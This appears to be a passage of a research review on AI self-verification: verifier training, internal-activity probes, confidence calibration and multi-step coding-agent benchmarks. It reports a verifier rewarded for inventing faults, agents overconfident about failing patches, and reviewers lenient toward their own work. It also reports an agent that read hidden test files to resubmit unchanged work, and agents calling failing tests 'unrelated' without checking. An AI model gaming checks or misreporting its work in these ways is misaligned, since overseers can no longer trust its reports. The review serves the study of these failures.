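Many tests include too few clean items to measure false alarms well. Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, asked five models from 2024 and early 2025 to explain 90 database queries about films and report any faults. They had planted faults in 75 of the queries, for example by replacing the relation between an actor and a film with "eats". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's reasoning model found similar numbers of these faults, 64 and 67, but Claude also reported faults in 5 of the 15 clean queries, while DeepSeek's model reported none.

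None of the differences in false alarms between the models was statistically significant. With no false alarms in 15 clean queries, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0% to 20%. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, only a third of the DeepSeek model's flags would be right if one query in ten were faulty. About 300 clean queries without a false alarm would lower the upper limit to 1.3%.

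More controls don't help if some of them contain errors. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a system for checking whether translations of mathematical statements into a formal language keep their meaning. In one published dataset, a numerical check flagged 41 translations that the dataset labels correct. Experts reviewed them and found real defects in all 41. A tester who trusted the labels would have wrongly counted them as false alarms.

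Labels can also mark correct work as faulty. Kim and colleagues discovered that 27 entries they had first classed as faulty referred to real papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of them, which would have counted as detections under the original labels but are false alarms under the corrected ones. Testers usually inspect only the apparent false alarms, which would not have revealed this mistake because these flags looked like correct detections.

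### Training checkers not to invent faults

The problem of invented faults was already clear in 2024, when OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that critiqued code to help human reviewers. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors planted subtle bugs in programs ChatGPT had written. OpenAI asked them to confirm that an existing critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. CriticGPT found many more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help.

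CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints than the human reviewers did. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the planted bug and also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues could shift this balance by adjusting how strongly a search procedure favoured longer critiques, but they did not know which balance would be best for training. Contractors who worked from CriticGPT's critiques, and could delete its comments, caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones.

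These comparisons mostly concern code with a known bug. They measure how often a critique contained an invented claim, which can happen even when the critique also names the real bug, but not how often CriticGPT would object to a correct program. The closest thing to a set of correct answers was a large collection of ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem in one of these, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When other contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they lowered the rating that much for only 6%. Many of the "flawless" answers did have faults, and the remaining 76% of CriticGPT's reports could have been anything from small but real faults to inventions.

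DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later trained a checker with a direct penalty for invented faults. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the checker reads a mathematical proof, lists any problems and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians had scored the same proofs. If s is their score and s′ is the checker's, the first version of the training reward was

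reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

Training a checker on scores alone penalises it for rejecting a correct proof, but not for inventing faults in a flawed one. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it skips a case. A checker that overlooks the missing case, reports a sign error that isn't there and gives 0.5 receives the full reward. The checker can therefore learn to guess that something is wrong and make up the reason.

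Shao and colleagues added a second model that reads the checker's analysis and judges whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. They trained this model on analyses graded by mathematicians and multiplied the checker's original reward by the second model's rating, so an accurate score with invented reasons received little reward. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. This suggests that a checker can learn to give better reasons without its verdicts becoming more accurate, an improvement that a test of verdicts alone would miss. But the quality ratings came from the second model, and the checker was trained to raise those ratings, so they may overstate the improvement. Shao and colleagues also don't report how often the checker rejected correct proofs.

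The same approach can filter a checker's objections after training. To label new proofs automatically, Shao and colleagues collected many analyses of each proof and had the second model review every analysis that reported a problem. They marked a proof as flawed only if the second model confirmed enough of the analyses that gave it the lowest score, and as correct only if it confirmed no reported problem. They discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to human experts. Checking whether a particular objection is valid is easier than searching a whole proof for faults, so extra analyses can find more errors without every false objection counting against the proof.

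A simpler precaution is to let the checker agree. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, and a critic could either endorse or dispute it before a weaker model judged whether it was right. The researchers compared this with a judge that heard only the first model's defence of its answer. In three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower with the critic. The share of right answers that the judge rejected stayed roughly the same, so the extra detections did not come from a general readiness to object. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and adding it didn't help. The study didn't test a critic that had to object, so it doesn't show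 how many false alarms the freedom to agree prevented.

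## Measurements of confidence and of internal activity

A model may have computed more about its answer than its one-word verdict conveys. Researchers look for this extra information by asking the model how confident it is and by examining the numbers inside the model as it processes its answer. If either measurement separates wrong answers from right ones better than the verdict does, a system could use it to catch errors that an ordinary self-check accepts.

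### A check of 7,227 trivia answers

Kumaran and colleagues made both measurements on natural errors in April 2026. Google's open model Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions in a few words, without reasoning, and stated its confidence by choosing one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A separate prompt repeated the question with the line "Your answer", and the model replied Y or N to indicate whether the answer was correct. It then answered the question a second time, with its verdict shown.

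Gemma confirmed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.67. With errors as the signal, the confirmed wrong answers are misses, although the paper calls them "false alarms". On the same convention, c is +1.34 (−1.34 in the paper), which means Gemma had a strong bias against reporting errors. With the same sensitivity and no bias (a c of zero), it would have flagged about 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones.

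Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answer to 79.2% on the second, a net gain of about 270 answers. Gemma changed 528 of the 540 wrong answers it had flagged, and about 330 wrong answers it had just confirmed. Roughly a third of the changed answers in each group became right. As in Li's study, the model could repair an error without having flagged it.

Some of Gemma's gain may have come from extra reasoning rather than from the check, since the first prompt prohibited reasoning and the second answers often contained some. Kamoi and colleagues warned about this kind of unequal comparison.

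### Planted answers to the same questions

Kumaran and colleagues also tested Gemma on wrong answers it had not produced. For 1,929 of the questions, GPT-4o wrote three false answers, or foils: a plausible one, one on the right topic but clearly wrong, and one from an unrelated subject. The table compares the foils with Gemma's own answers to the same questions. The signs of c are reversed so that errors are the signal.

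| Answer under review | Wrong answers missed | Sensitivity d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% | 1.78 | 1.14 |
| Plausible foil | 31% | 2.57 | 0.78 |
| Clearly wrong foil | 11% | 3.07 | 0.33 |
| Unrelated foil | 2% | 5.08 | 0.14 |

This is direct evidence that planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones, even when a capable model tries to make them plausible. At these rates, Gemma would miss 59 of 100 natural errors, but a tester who estimated the number missed from its performance on plausible foils would get only 18.

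One reason for the gap is that Gemma's own errors fall on questions that are hard for it, while the foils cover all the questions, including the many it had answered correctly. After seeing a foil, Gemma answered 75% to 83% of the questions correctly. It could often reject a foil because it could produce the right answer, which was less often true for its own errors. Comparing only questions that Gemma had answered wrongly would remove this difference.

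The prompt also called each foil "the candidate's answer", so the apparent author changed along with the wording and plausibility of the answer. All three kinds of foil had this label, so it can't explain why misses fell from 31% to 2% as the foils became less plausible. But the experiment can't show how much of the gap between Gemma's own errors and the plausible foils is due to authorship. The fall in c also doesn't prove that Gemma's threshold for objecting dropped, because c depends on how obvious the errors are too. Gemma confirmed at least 97% of right answers in every condition.

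### What activity after the answer predicts

To look inside the model, Kumaran and colleagues used linear probes. A linear probe takes a token's activations at one layer, which in Gemma are 5,376 numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and the function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b to examples with known outcomes, without changing the model, and then test the probe on other examples.

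They took the activations from the line break immediately after the answer. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that token, so the later request to verify could not have influenced them. An earlier study led by Kumaran, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), found that the model's stated confidence draws on activity at this position.

The table gives the AUROC of the probe and of the best prediction from other measures, such as stated confidence and the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

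| Outcome to predict | Other measures | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's verdict, all answers | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Gemma's verdict, wrong answers only | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Whether Gemma changes a wrong answer | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Whether a changed wrong answer becomes right | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The high figures for the verdict show that it is largely settled before anyone asks for it. The probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict and only 0.46 with whether the answer was right, so the figures do not show that Gemma had internally recognised the 68% of errors it confirmed.

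The probe's ability to predict which repairs will succeed is better evidence that the model's internal activity contains information missing from its verdict, because neither the verdict nor stated confidence could predict this. Its AUROC of 0.61 is modest, though. The probe reached 0.68 with a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.86 when Gemma labelled how two sentences relate. But a probe trained to predict successful repairs on trivia did little better than chance on the labelling task, and one trained on the labelling task did no better than chance on trivia, so a developer would probably need a new probe for each kind of task.

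A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so Kumaran and colleagues tested whether activity at the line break affects the verdict. On 1,000 questions, they replaced the representation of the answer with an average over other answers. This reduced d′, which measures how well Gemma told right answers from wrong ones, from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original activations at one position in one layer, a method called activation patching. Restoring the line break at layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89, recovering 74% of the loss. Restoring the token after it had no effect, even though a probe could also predict the verdict from it.

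Activity at the line break is therefore sufficient for much of the check, but it isn't necessary, since removing it alone changed almost nothing. In some middle layers, removing activity at both the line break and the answer's last token did more damage than removing it at the last token alone, which suggests that the two positions hold overlapping information.

### Information lost at the threshold

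Sometimes a verdict is uninformative because the threshold is in the wrong place. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 600 valid conclusions from logical arguments and 600 versions with a planted error. The model answered YES to all 1,200, so its accuracy was 50%. But a linear probe separated valid conclusions from faulty ones with an AUROC of 0.96.

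Most of this information was available without examining the model's internal activity. Before a model picks a word, it gives every possible word a score. The gap between the scores for YES and NO separated faulty conclusions from sound ones with an AUROC of 0.89. YES always scored higher, but by less when the conclusion was faulty. Villuri and colleagues subtracted one fitted number from the gap and raised accuracy to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the gap did almost as well as the probe, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.99.

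Gemma's high threshold on trivia may hide information in the same way. A developer who can see the scores for Y and N could try moving the threshold before training a probe. But the logic test used planted errors, and the foil experiment suggests that the signal would be weaker for natural errors.

### Error signals that did not lead to repairs

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gap between how well internal activity and stated confidence predict errors. They trained probes on 100 competition mathematics problems to predict whether a model's written reasoning had reached a wrong answer. On 200 other problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.95, while the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.67. Stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

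The 0.95 comes from the best of five models tested on separate problems. The other four ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. Even for Qwen2.5-3B, the figure was only 0.80 in an analysis of 89 solutions that compared different points in the reasoning. In that analysis, activity at the end of the first step already predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.79, while a classifier based on the words of that step reached 0.59.

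Yuan and colleagues interpret the early signal as awareness of an error that the text conceals. But after one step, a probe could also predict failure by detecting that the problem is hard. To control for difficulty, they compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The probe for Qwen2.5-3B gave wrong solutions a higher average error score (0.48) than right ones (0.28), so difficulty can't fully explain the signal. That comparison used only 18 problems, and the difference was small for one larger model and reversed for a reasoning model.

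They then tried to use the signal to improve answers in four ways:

- They subtracted the probe's error direction from the activations while the model wrote. Accuracy changed by between −6 and +4 percentage points.
- They generated 12 solutions per problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. This got 62% right with the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. At least one of the 12 was right on 88% of problems.
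- They asked the models to revise. Revising every answer lowered accuracy by 3 points, and revising only the answers that the key marked wrong raised it by 1 point.
- They copied activations from a right solution into a wrong one. An equal mixture of the two reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to zero, because its output became incoherent.

The revision result shows that better detection would hardly have helped these models, since even perfect detection gained only one point. Hegde found the same bottleneck in an older model. Yuan and colleagues go further and conclude that the signal reflects the quality of the reasoning but doesn't influence it. The copying experiment can't establish this, because it replaced everything encoded in the activations along with any error signal. When Yuan and colleagues removed only the error direction in the same experiment, the larger model's accuracy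 rose from 33% to 47%, but those percentages suggest that it solved only two more problems out of about 15.

A probe can also detect an error without predicting whether it will change the final answer. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted wrong intermediate results in the model's earlier turns on arithmetic problems. Their probes detected the planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model configurations. The same probes performed at chance (0.47 to 0.53) at predicting whether the error would make the model answer incorrectly on a problem it otherwise got right.

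Goel and colleagues also used the probe to trigger repairs. When the model redid the step before the alarm, it corrected only slightly more answers than it made wrong. Generating several continuations and keeping the one with the lowest error score worked better. With Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected four answers and made none wrong, but four repairs are too few to show that the method is safe.

### What a correctness probe may measure

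A probe trained on right and wrong answers may learn to detect whether the model would endorse an answer instead of whether the answer is right. The two usually agree, so high accuracy on ordinary examples doesn't show which one the probe detects. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, July 2026) tested probes on cases where they conflict, namely right answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses. A probe that detects correctness should score the rejected right answers higher, and one that detects endorsement should do the reverse.

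Lu built simple probes from the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers, without using the model's judgements. Each probe was built from either mathematics problems or questions about film actors and tested on the other subject. In all eight comparisons (four models, two directions of transfer), the probe tended to rank wrong answers the model had endorsed above right answers it had rejected, with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.87. The probes therefore mostly repeated the model's mistakes in the cases where a second opinion would be most useful.

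The result has a narrow scope. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and Lu kept only high-confidence judgements on questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Yuan and colleagues also trained and tested their probe on the same kind of problem. Their probe probably did more than repeat the model's verdict, because its AUROC was 0.95, well above the 0.72 they got from the probability that the model assigned to its answer being true. The problem's difficulty and the form of the written solution could still explain part of the difference.

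Two other studies suggest that such explanations account for much of what probes detect. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations as it read a question to predict whether it would answer correctly, then made the same prediction from a different model's activations. Across all questions, the other model's activations generally worked about as well, which suggests that the probes mostly detected how hard the question was. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics.

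*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with simple features of the written reasoning, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked. On hard mathematics problems, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.81 for two Qwen3 reasoning models, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for the text features.

They also had the model continue from many points in each wrong solution to find where the solution became unrecoverable, meaning the first step after which almost no continuation succeeded. No single probe located this step more accurately than a rule that used only the length of the solution. In the larger model, the main probe missed errors more often in solutions that had become unrecoverable. It rated 81% of these solutions as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of the wrong solutions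 that had remained recoverable throughout.

Probes can still make stated confidence more accurate. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes training a model to state the probability that a probe had assigned to its answers. The trained model's confidence was better calibrated on factual questions, and users no longer needed access to its activations to get the estimate. But neither the probe nor the trained model detected wrong answers that the model gave consistently, and a vote over repeated attempts would miss these errors too.

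### Stated confidence and the scale it uses

When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, models mostly use a few of the numbers. In *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were right.

Dai and Wang found that a confidence scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better for every model they tested. One of their measures was the M-ratio, but they computed both parts of that ratio from the same confidence scores, a flaw that led Cacioli to withdraw a similar analysis. A separate measure of how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones also improved slightly, from 1.84 to 1.92 for GPT-5.2.

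### Agents predicting their own success

Confidence matters more when a model has worked on a task for many steps and a person must decide whether to trust the result. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested three leading models of the time on 100 difficult software repairs. One agent wrote each patch, and another agent built on the same model estimated the chance that the patch would pass the hidden tests. The second agent could read the code but not run it.

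Some agents gave their estimates after seeing only the task, others gave them after reviewing the finished patch, and a third group was told to look for bugs in the patch first.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the work | Estimate after an ordinary review | Estimate after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
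| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average estimate was far above the actual success rate. The estimates also did little to separate good patches from bad ones. After an ordinary review, AUROC was 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude. Estimates made before the work had higher AUROCs, at 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but seeing the patch gave no clear advantage. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer and draws attention away from the difficulty of the task.

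The reviewer looking for bugs sometimes found problems that an ordinary reviewer had missed. One patch, which failed, added a missing field to a list of data that a library catalogue should fetch. The ordinary reviewer thought the change was sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25%, after noticing that a later function would still leave the field out of the response.

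Across all tasks, this instruction reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, however, it lowered estimates by 11 percentage points for good patches and 12 for bad ones, and AUROC did not improve. Calibration improved because GPT gave lower estimates for good and bad patches alike, and most patches in these tasks failed. Kaddour and colleagues reduced GPT's calibration error to 0.01 by rescaling its ordinary estimates to match known outcomes. Rescaling doesn't change which patches rank highest, so GPT's estimates were still a poor guide to which ones to accept.

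Searching for bugs lowered the other two models' estimates more for failing patches than for passing ones, by 18 points versus 5 for Gemini and 16 versus 8 for Claude. AUROC rose to 0.57 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. This may be a real improvement in telling good patches from bad, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Doubts during the work were not much more useful. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, below its actual success rate. The drop was similar whether the patch later passed or failed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that a single score for confidence at every step can mix real foresight with the effects of task difficulty and how far along the agent is.

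*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found agents overconfident, with stated confidence exceeding success rates under all three methods it tested. It recommends using such scores for ranking rather than as probabilities. But ranking was also weak on the software repairs, where AUROCs were between 0.51 and 0.64.

### Withdrawing an answer

A model can also express doubt by withdrawing an answer instead of giving a confidence number. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models 524 questions, on tasks ranging from learning invented words to comparing quantities. On most of the tasks, each model could keep or withdraw its answer after giving it. Cacioli subtracted the withdrawal rate for right answers from the rate for wrong answers, which gives Youden's J with a withdrawal as the flag.

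Five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew over 90% of its answers even though almost all of them were right. Eight models withdrew wrong answers clearly more often than right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average difference between the two rates, 39 percentage points, but ranked ninth in accuracy. GLM-5, the most accurate model, had a difference of 15 points.

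Cacioli describes the rankings by accuracy and by self-monitoring as approximately inverted, but accurate models make few errors from which to measure self-monitoring. On one set of 88 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made two mistakes and withdrew both, which gave it a difference of 93 points. Without that set, its average difference would fall from 39 to 26 points.

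## Agents working without an outside check

Coding agents are poor at estimating whether their own patches will pass. This matters most when nobody else checks the patches, because each new task then builds on the previous work, including any mistakes. Two benchmarks from late 2026 study this by giving agents a series of requests on the same software project. After each request, the researchers grade the project with tests the agent never sees and don't tell it the result.

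### Twenty requests in a row

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) describes the larger of the two, BOBA-Bench. It has 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. A language model wrote each request's specification from the tests that developers had added at that point in the project's history. Models from three families then had to agree that the specification contained everything an engineer would need. The agent receives one request at a time, in a new conversation, and starts from the code it left after the previous request. It can run code and write its own tests, and it submits when it considers the request complete. A chain counts as complete if the project passes all the hidden tests after the last request, including those for earlier requests.

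Across ten models, with eight attempts per chain, agents completed an average of 51% of chains. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored highest at 67%, and its older Opus 4.8 scored lowest at 39%. Every request passed straight away, without breaking anything that had worked before, in only 39% of all attempts. The agents completed about 95% of requests taken one at a time.

Much of that drop would be expected in any long series. An agent that succeeds on 95% of independent requests completes 20 in a row only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Opus 5.5 made its first mistake at a rate of about 2.8% per request. At that rate, 57% of its chains would contain no mistake ((1 − 0.028)²⁰), and 56% actually contained none. The low completion rate therefore doesn't prove that one mistake causes others.

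Cuadron and Gupta tested that separately. They first checked whether agents write code that is hard to build on. When an agent's code had passed the hidden tests for all earlier requests, the agent did nearly as well on the next request starting from its own code as from the developers' code, with an average difference of one percentage point across 11 models. They then had five models continue after wrongly submitting a request as complete, and counted only failures of the next request's own tests. The models failed 22% to 30% of these next requests, compared with 4% to 17% when the previous request had passed.

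Requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder, which explains part of this increase. As a control for that difficulty, three of the models attempted the same requests starting from the developers' code.

| Model | Failures after the model's own undetected mistake | Failures on the same requests from the developers' code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% |
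| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed about twice as often on its own faulty code, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, failed more than four times as often. For Fable 5, the difference could be due to chance.

Most mistakes stayed in the code. Only 27% of the tests that failed at some point in a chain passed again later. In 44% of cases, the first failure in a chain was in something that had already worked, usually something the same agent had built for an earlier request. In one chain, GPT-5.6 had added three decorators (markers placed above a function) to a command-line library. Two of them registered a command even when used alone. The next request was to make the decorators work together. In its new conversation, the agent checked for earlier behaviour to preserve, saw that the decorators dated from the latest commit, and concluded that there was nothing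 to preserve. Its redesign worked for combined decorators but broke those two when used alone, although all 41 of the project's visible tests of that component passed.

### Reviewing the finished work

One remedy would be to have a second model review each submission. For each of the ten models, Cuadron and Gupta paired 109 wrong implementations with correct ones that the same model had written for the same requests. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 items without being told which model had written each one. They could write and run tests before accepting or rejecting an item.

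The table shows five of the reviewers. The last two columns follow from the first two.

| Reviewer | Wrong implementations accepted | Correct implementations rejected | Youden's J | Sensitivity d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
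| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

Seven of the ten models were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three OpenAI models were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. No model had a J above 0.15. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 were about equally sensitive, and Opus 5 had a lower J only because it flagged less. Even with the best threshold, a d′ of 0.7 would limit either model's J to about 0.27, which is still low.

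The OpenAI models were much less strict with their own work, although nothing identified it as theirs. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected only 14% to 34% of their own correct implementations, compared with 45% to 61% of other models'. Because they accepted more of their own work whether it was right or wrong, the difference is mainly a lower threshold for accepting it. A fresh context with no author's name therefore doesn't always remove a model's leniency towards its own work.

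These results are far worse than those of Khullar and colleagues, who found that GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh context with an AUROC of 0.99. A d′ of 0.7 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.69, so the reviewers' extreme thresholds can't explain the gap.

The matched pairs may explain some of it. When each problem has only one patch, the failing patches tend to come from harder problems, so a reviewer can do well partly by recognising which problems are hard. That doesn't help when every wrong implementation is paired with a correct one for the same request. But matching probably isn't the whole explanation, because the agents that predicted their own success on unmatched software repairs had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.64.

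A difference in how the faulty code was written fits all three results better. In the two studies with poor results, agents wrote the code over many steps and could test it as they went, so they had probably already fixed the mistakes a reviewer would notice first. The models in Khullar and colleagues' study wrote each patch in a single reply. Other differences may also matter. Some of BOBA's wrong implementations broke behaviour from an earlier request that the current specification doesn't mention, and in others the hidden test may have been at fault. A model that re-examined doubtful cases attributed about 17% of all failures in the main run to tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. Even if the same share of the wrong implementations were really acceptable, the lenient reviewers would still have accepted most of the rest.

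### What one message achieves

Cuadron and Gupta next tested how little outside help an agent needs. After a failed request, they told the agent that external verification had failed and that it should fix the project, without saying what was wrong. They used the hidden tests to determine when to send this message, so the procedure had answer access, but only to one bit of information, whether the work had passed. The results are therefore an upper limit on what the same message could achieve with a less reliable checker.

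In the benchmark's standard setting, each repair took place in a new conversation that contained the specification and the message. Allowing one repair after each failed request except the last raised average completion from 51% to 59%. The gain was statistically clear for seven of the ten models and ranged from 1 percentage point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The repairs also did damage, raising the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point by 3 to 9 percentage points.

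In a separate experiment with five models, each agent kept one conversation throughout the chain, so it could still see how it had written the faulty code. A single message that something was wrong led the models to repair 29% to 45% of their failed requests. When they got such a message after every failure, completion rose by 8 to 16 percentage points. Completion was defined more strictly here, since every request had to pass, after at most one repair, before the chain could continue. Restarting from the same faulty code in a new conversation, without the message, did not help, so the benefit came from learning that something was wrong.

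Naming the failing tests helped more than repeating the bare message. The table gives the share of failed requests that the models repaired.

| Setting | Model | One bare message | One message naming the failing tests | Repeated bare messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | GPT-5.6 | 30.0% | 46.4% | 53.9% after eight |
| Same conversation | Kimi K3 | 29.5% | 46.8% | 58.7% after eight |
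| New conversation | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 44.5% | 28.8% after four |
| New conversation | GPT-6.1 | 12.6% | 37.1% | 14.4% after four |

In the same conversation, agents needed about three bare messages to match the result of one that named the tests, and in a new conversation four bare messages did not match it. These results don't show how much keeping the old conversation helps, because the models and the failed requests differ between the two settings. In new conversations, repairs that started from named tests broke a working test in about 12% of rounds, compared with 5% to 7% for repairs that started from the bare message.

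In the same-conversation experiment, the models failed the next request 3% to 12% of the time after a successful repair and 23% to 31% of the time after an unsuccessful one. Some of this difference may arise because mistakes that are easy to repair occur in easier parts of a project.

### What false rejections cost

A real checker would also reject some correct work. Cuadron and Gupta simulated this with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra on 100 chains in the same-conversation setting. They sent the message after every failure and after a chosen share of correct submissions, picked at random.

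| Correct submissions rejected | GPT-5.6, chains completed | GPT-6 Astra, chains completed |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 44% | 49% |
| None | 60% | 64% |
| One in ten | 58% | 64% |
| Half | 47% | 53% |

The gain fell by at most 2 points when the simulated checker rejected a tenth of the correct work, but most of it disappeared when the checker rejected half. The strict reviewers in the earlier experiment also rejected about half of the correct work. They accepted 40% to 55% of wrong implementations too, which the simulated checker never did, so using one of them as the checker would probably achieve little.

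After a false rejection, the agents' needless repairs broke something that the hidden tests cover only about 1.5% of the time, a far lower rate than in the studies where models revised mathematics answers. The agents hardly ever resubmitted correct work unchanged. In about 97% of cases they altered the code and it still passed, though the changes may have damaged behaviour that the tests don't cover. When half of the correct submissions were rejected, needless repairs accounted for about a third of all calls to the model.

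False rejections were riskier in the standard setting, where a new conversation starts with an instruction to fix code that isn't broken. With one false rejection in ten, needless repairs broke a working test in 3.5% to 11.4% of cases, depending on the model. Opus 5.5 completed 76% of these chains with a perfect checker, 69% with no checker, and 67% with a checker that rejected half of its correct work.

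The experiment also shows that a test is hard to keep blind when the checker can open files. In a first run, the list of planned false rejections was in a folder that the agents could read. GPT-5.6 read at least one file there in 13% to 19% of attempts, and it resubmitted correct work unchanged after 11% of the false rejections. When the researchers moved the files out of reach and repeated the run, the rate of unchanged resubmissions fell to 1.4%.

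### Passing one's own tests

In BOBA-Bench, agents ran tests before submitting their work on 97% of requests. Submissions that followed a passing test run still failed the request's hidden tests 8.3% of the time, almost the same as the 8.6% rate for all submissions.

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a different design. The benchmark, built at the Chinese company Tencent, has 73 tasks in four programming languages. In each task, an agent builds one feature of a program in 2 to 10 stages within a single conversation. The ten agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of their finished features passed the tests of the whole feature.

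Nearly three-quarters of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Of these, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the stage's new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. When the agent's earlier stage had failed, only 24.5% of the stages that ended with its own tests passing were right.

The percentages published for the same data imply that about 15% of faulty stages and 13% of correct ones ended with a failing self-test, which gives self-tests a J of about 0.03 as a checker. The tests may still have helped, because agents run them repeatedly and fix what fails before the final run.

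When a stage ended with a failing self-test, the agent usually stated that the failure was unrelated or had existed before (321 of 367 stages). It had checked this by running the test on the original code in only 23 of those cases. The explanation may often have been true, since 45% of the stages that ended with a failing self-test passed the hidden tests.

Trusting a failing test can also cause harm. In one BOBA chain, Fable 5 had correctly changed how a program writes named entries, but two of the project's old tests still expected a colon after the name. Two requests later, in a new conversation, the agent ran those tests and they failed. It confirmed that they had already failed before its latest change, then added the colon to make them pass, which undid its own correct work.

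Breaking something that already worked accounted for nearly half of the first failures in BOBA-Bench but was uncommon in FeatureArc, where 72.9% of failed later stages involved a mistake that an earlier stage had left in the code. Part of the difference may be that FeatureArc agents could still see their earlier specifications in the conversation, while BOBA agents couldn't. Even with that access, in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, Wang and colleagues found no sign that the agent had noticed the earlier error. Three language models made these judgements, and a researcher who independently labelled 60 of the stages agreed with them on 56. Agents repaired the error in 34 of the 50 stages where they did notice it.

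### Tests that repeat the author's mistake

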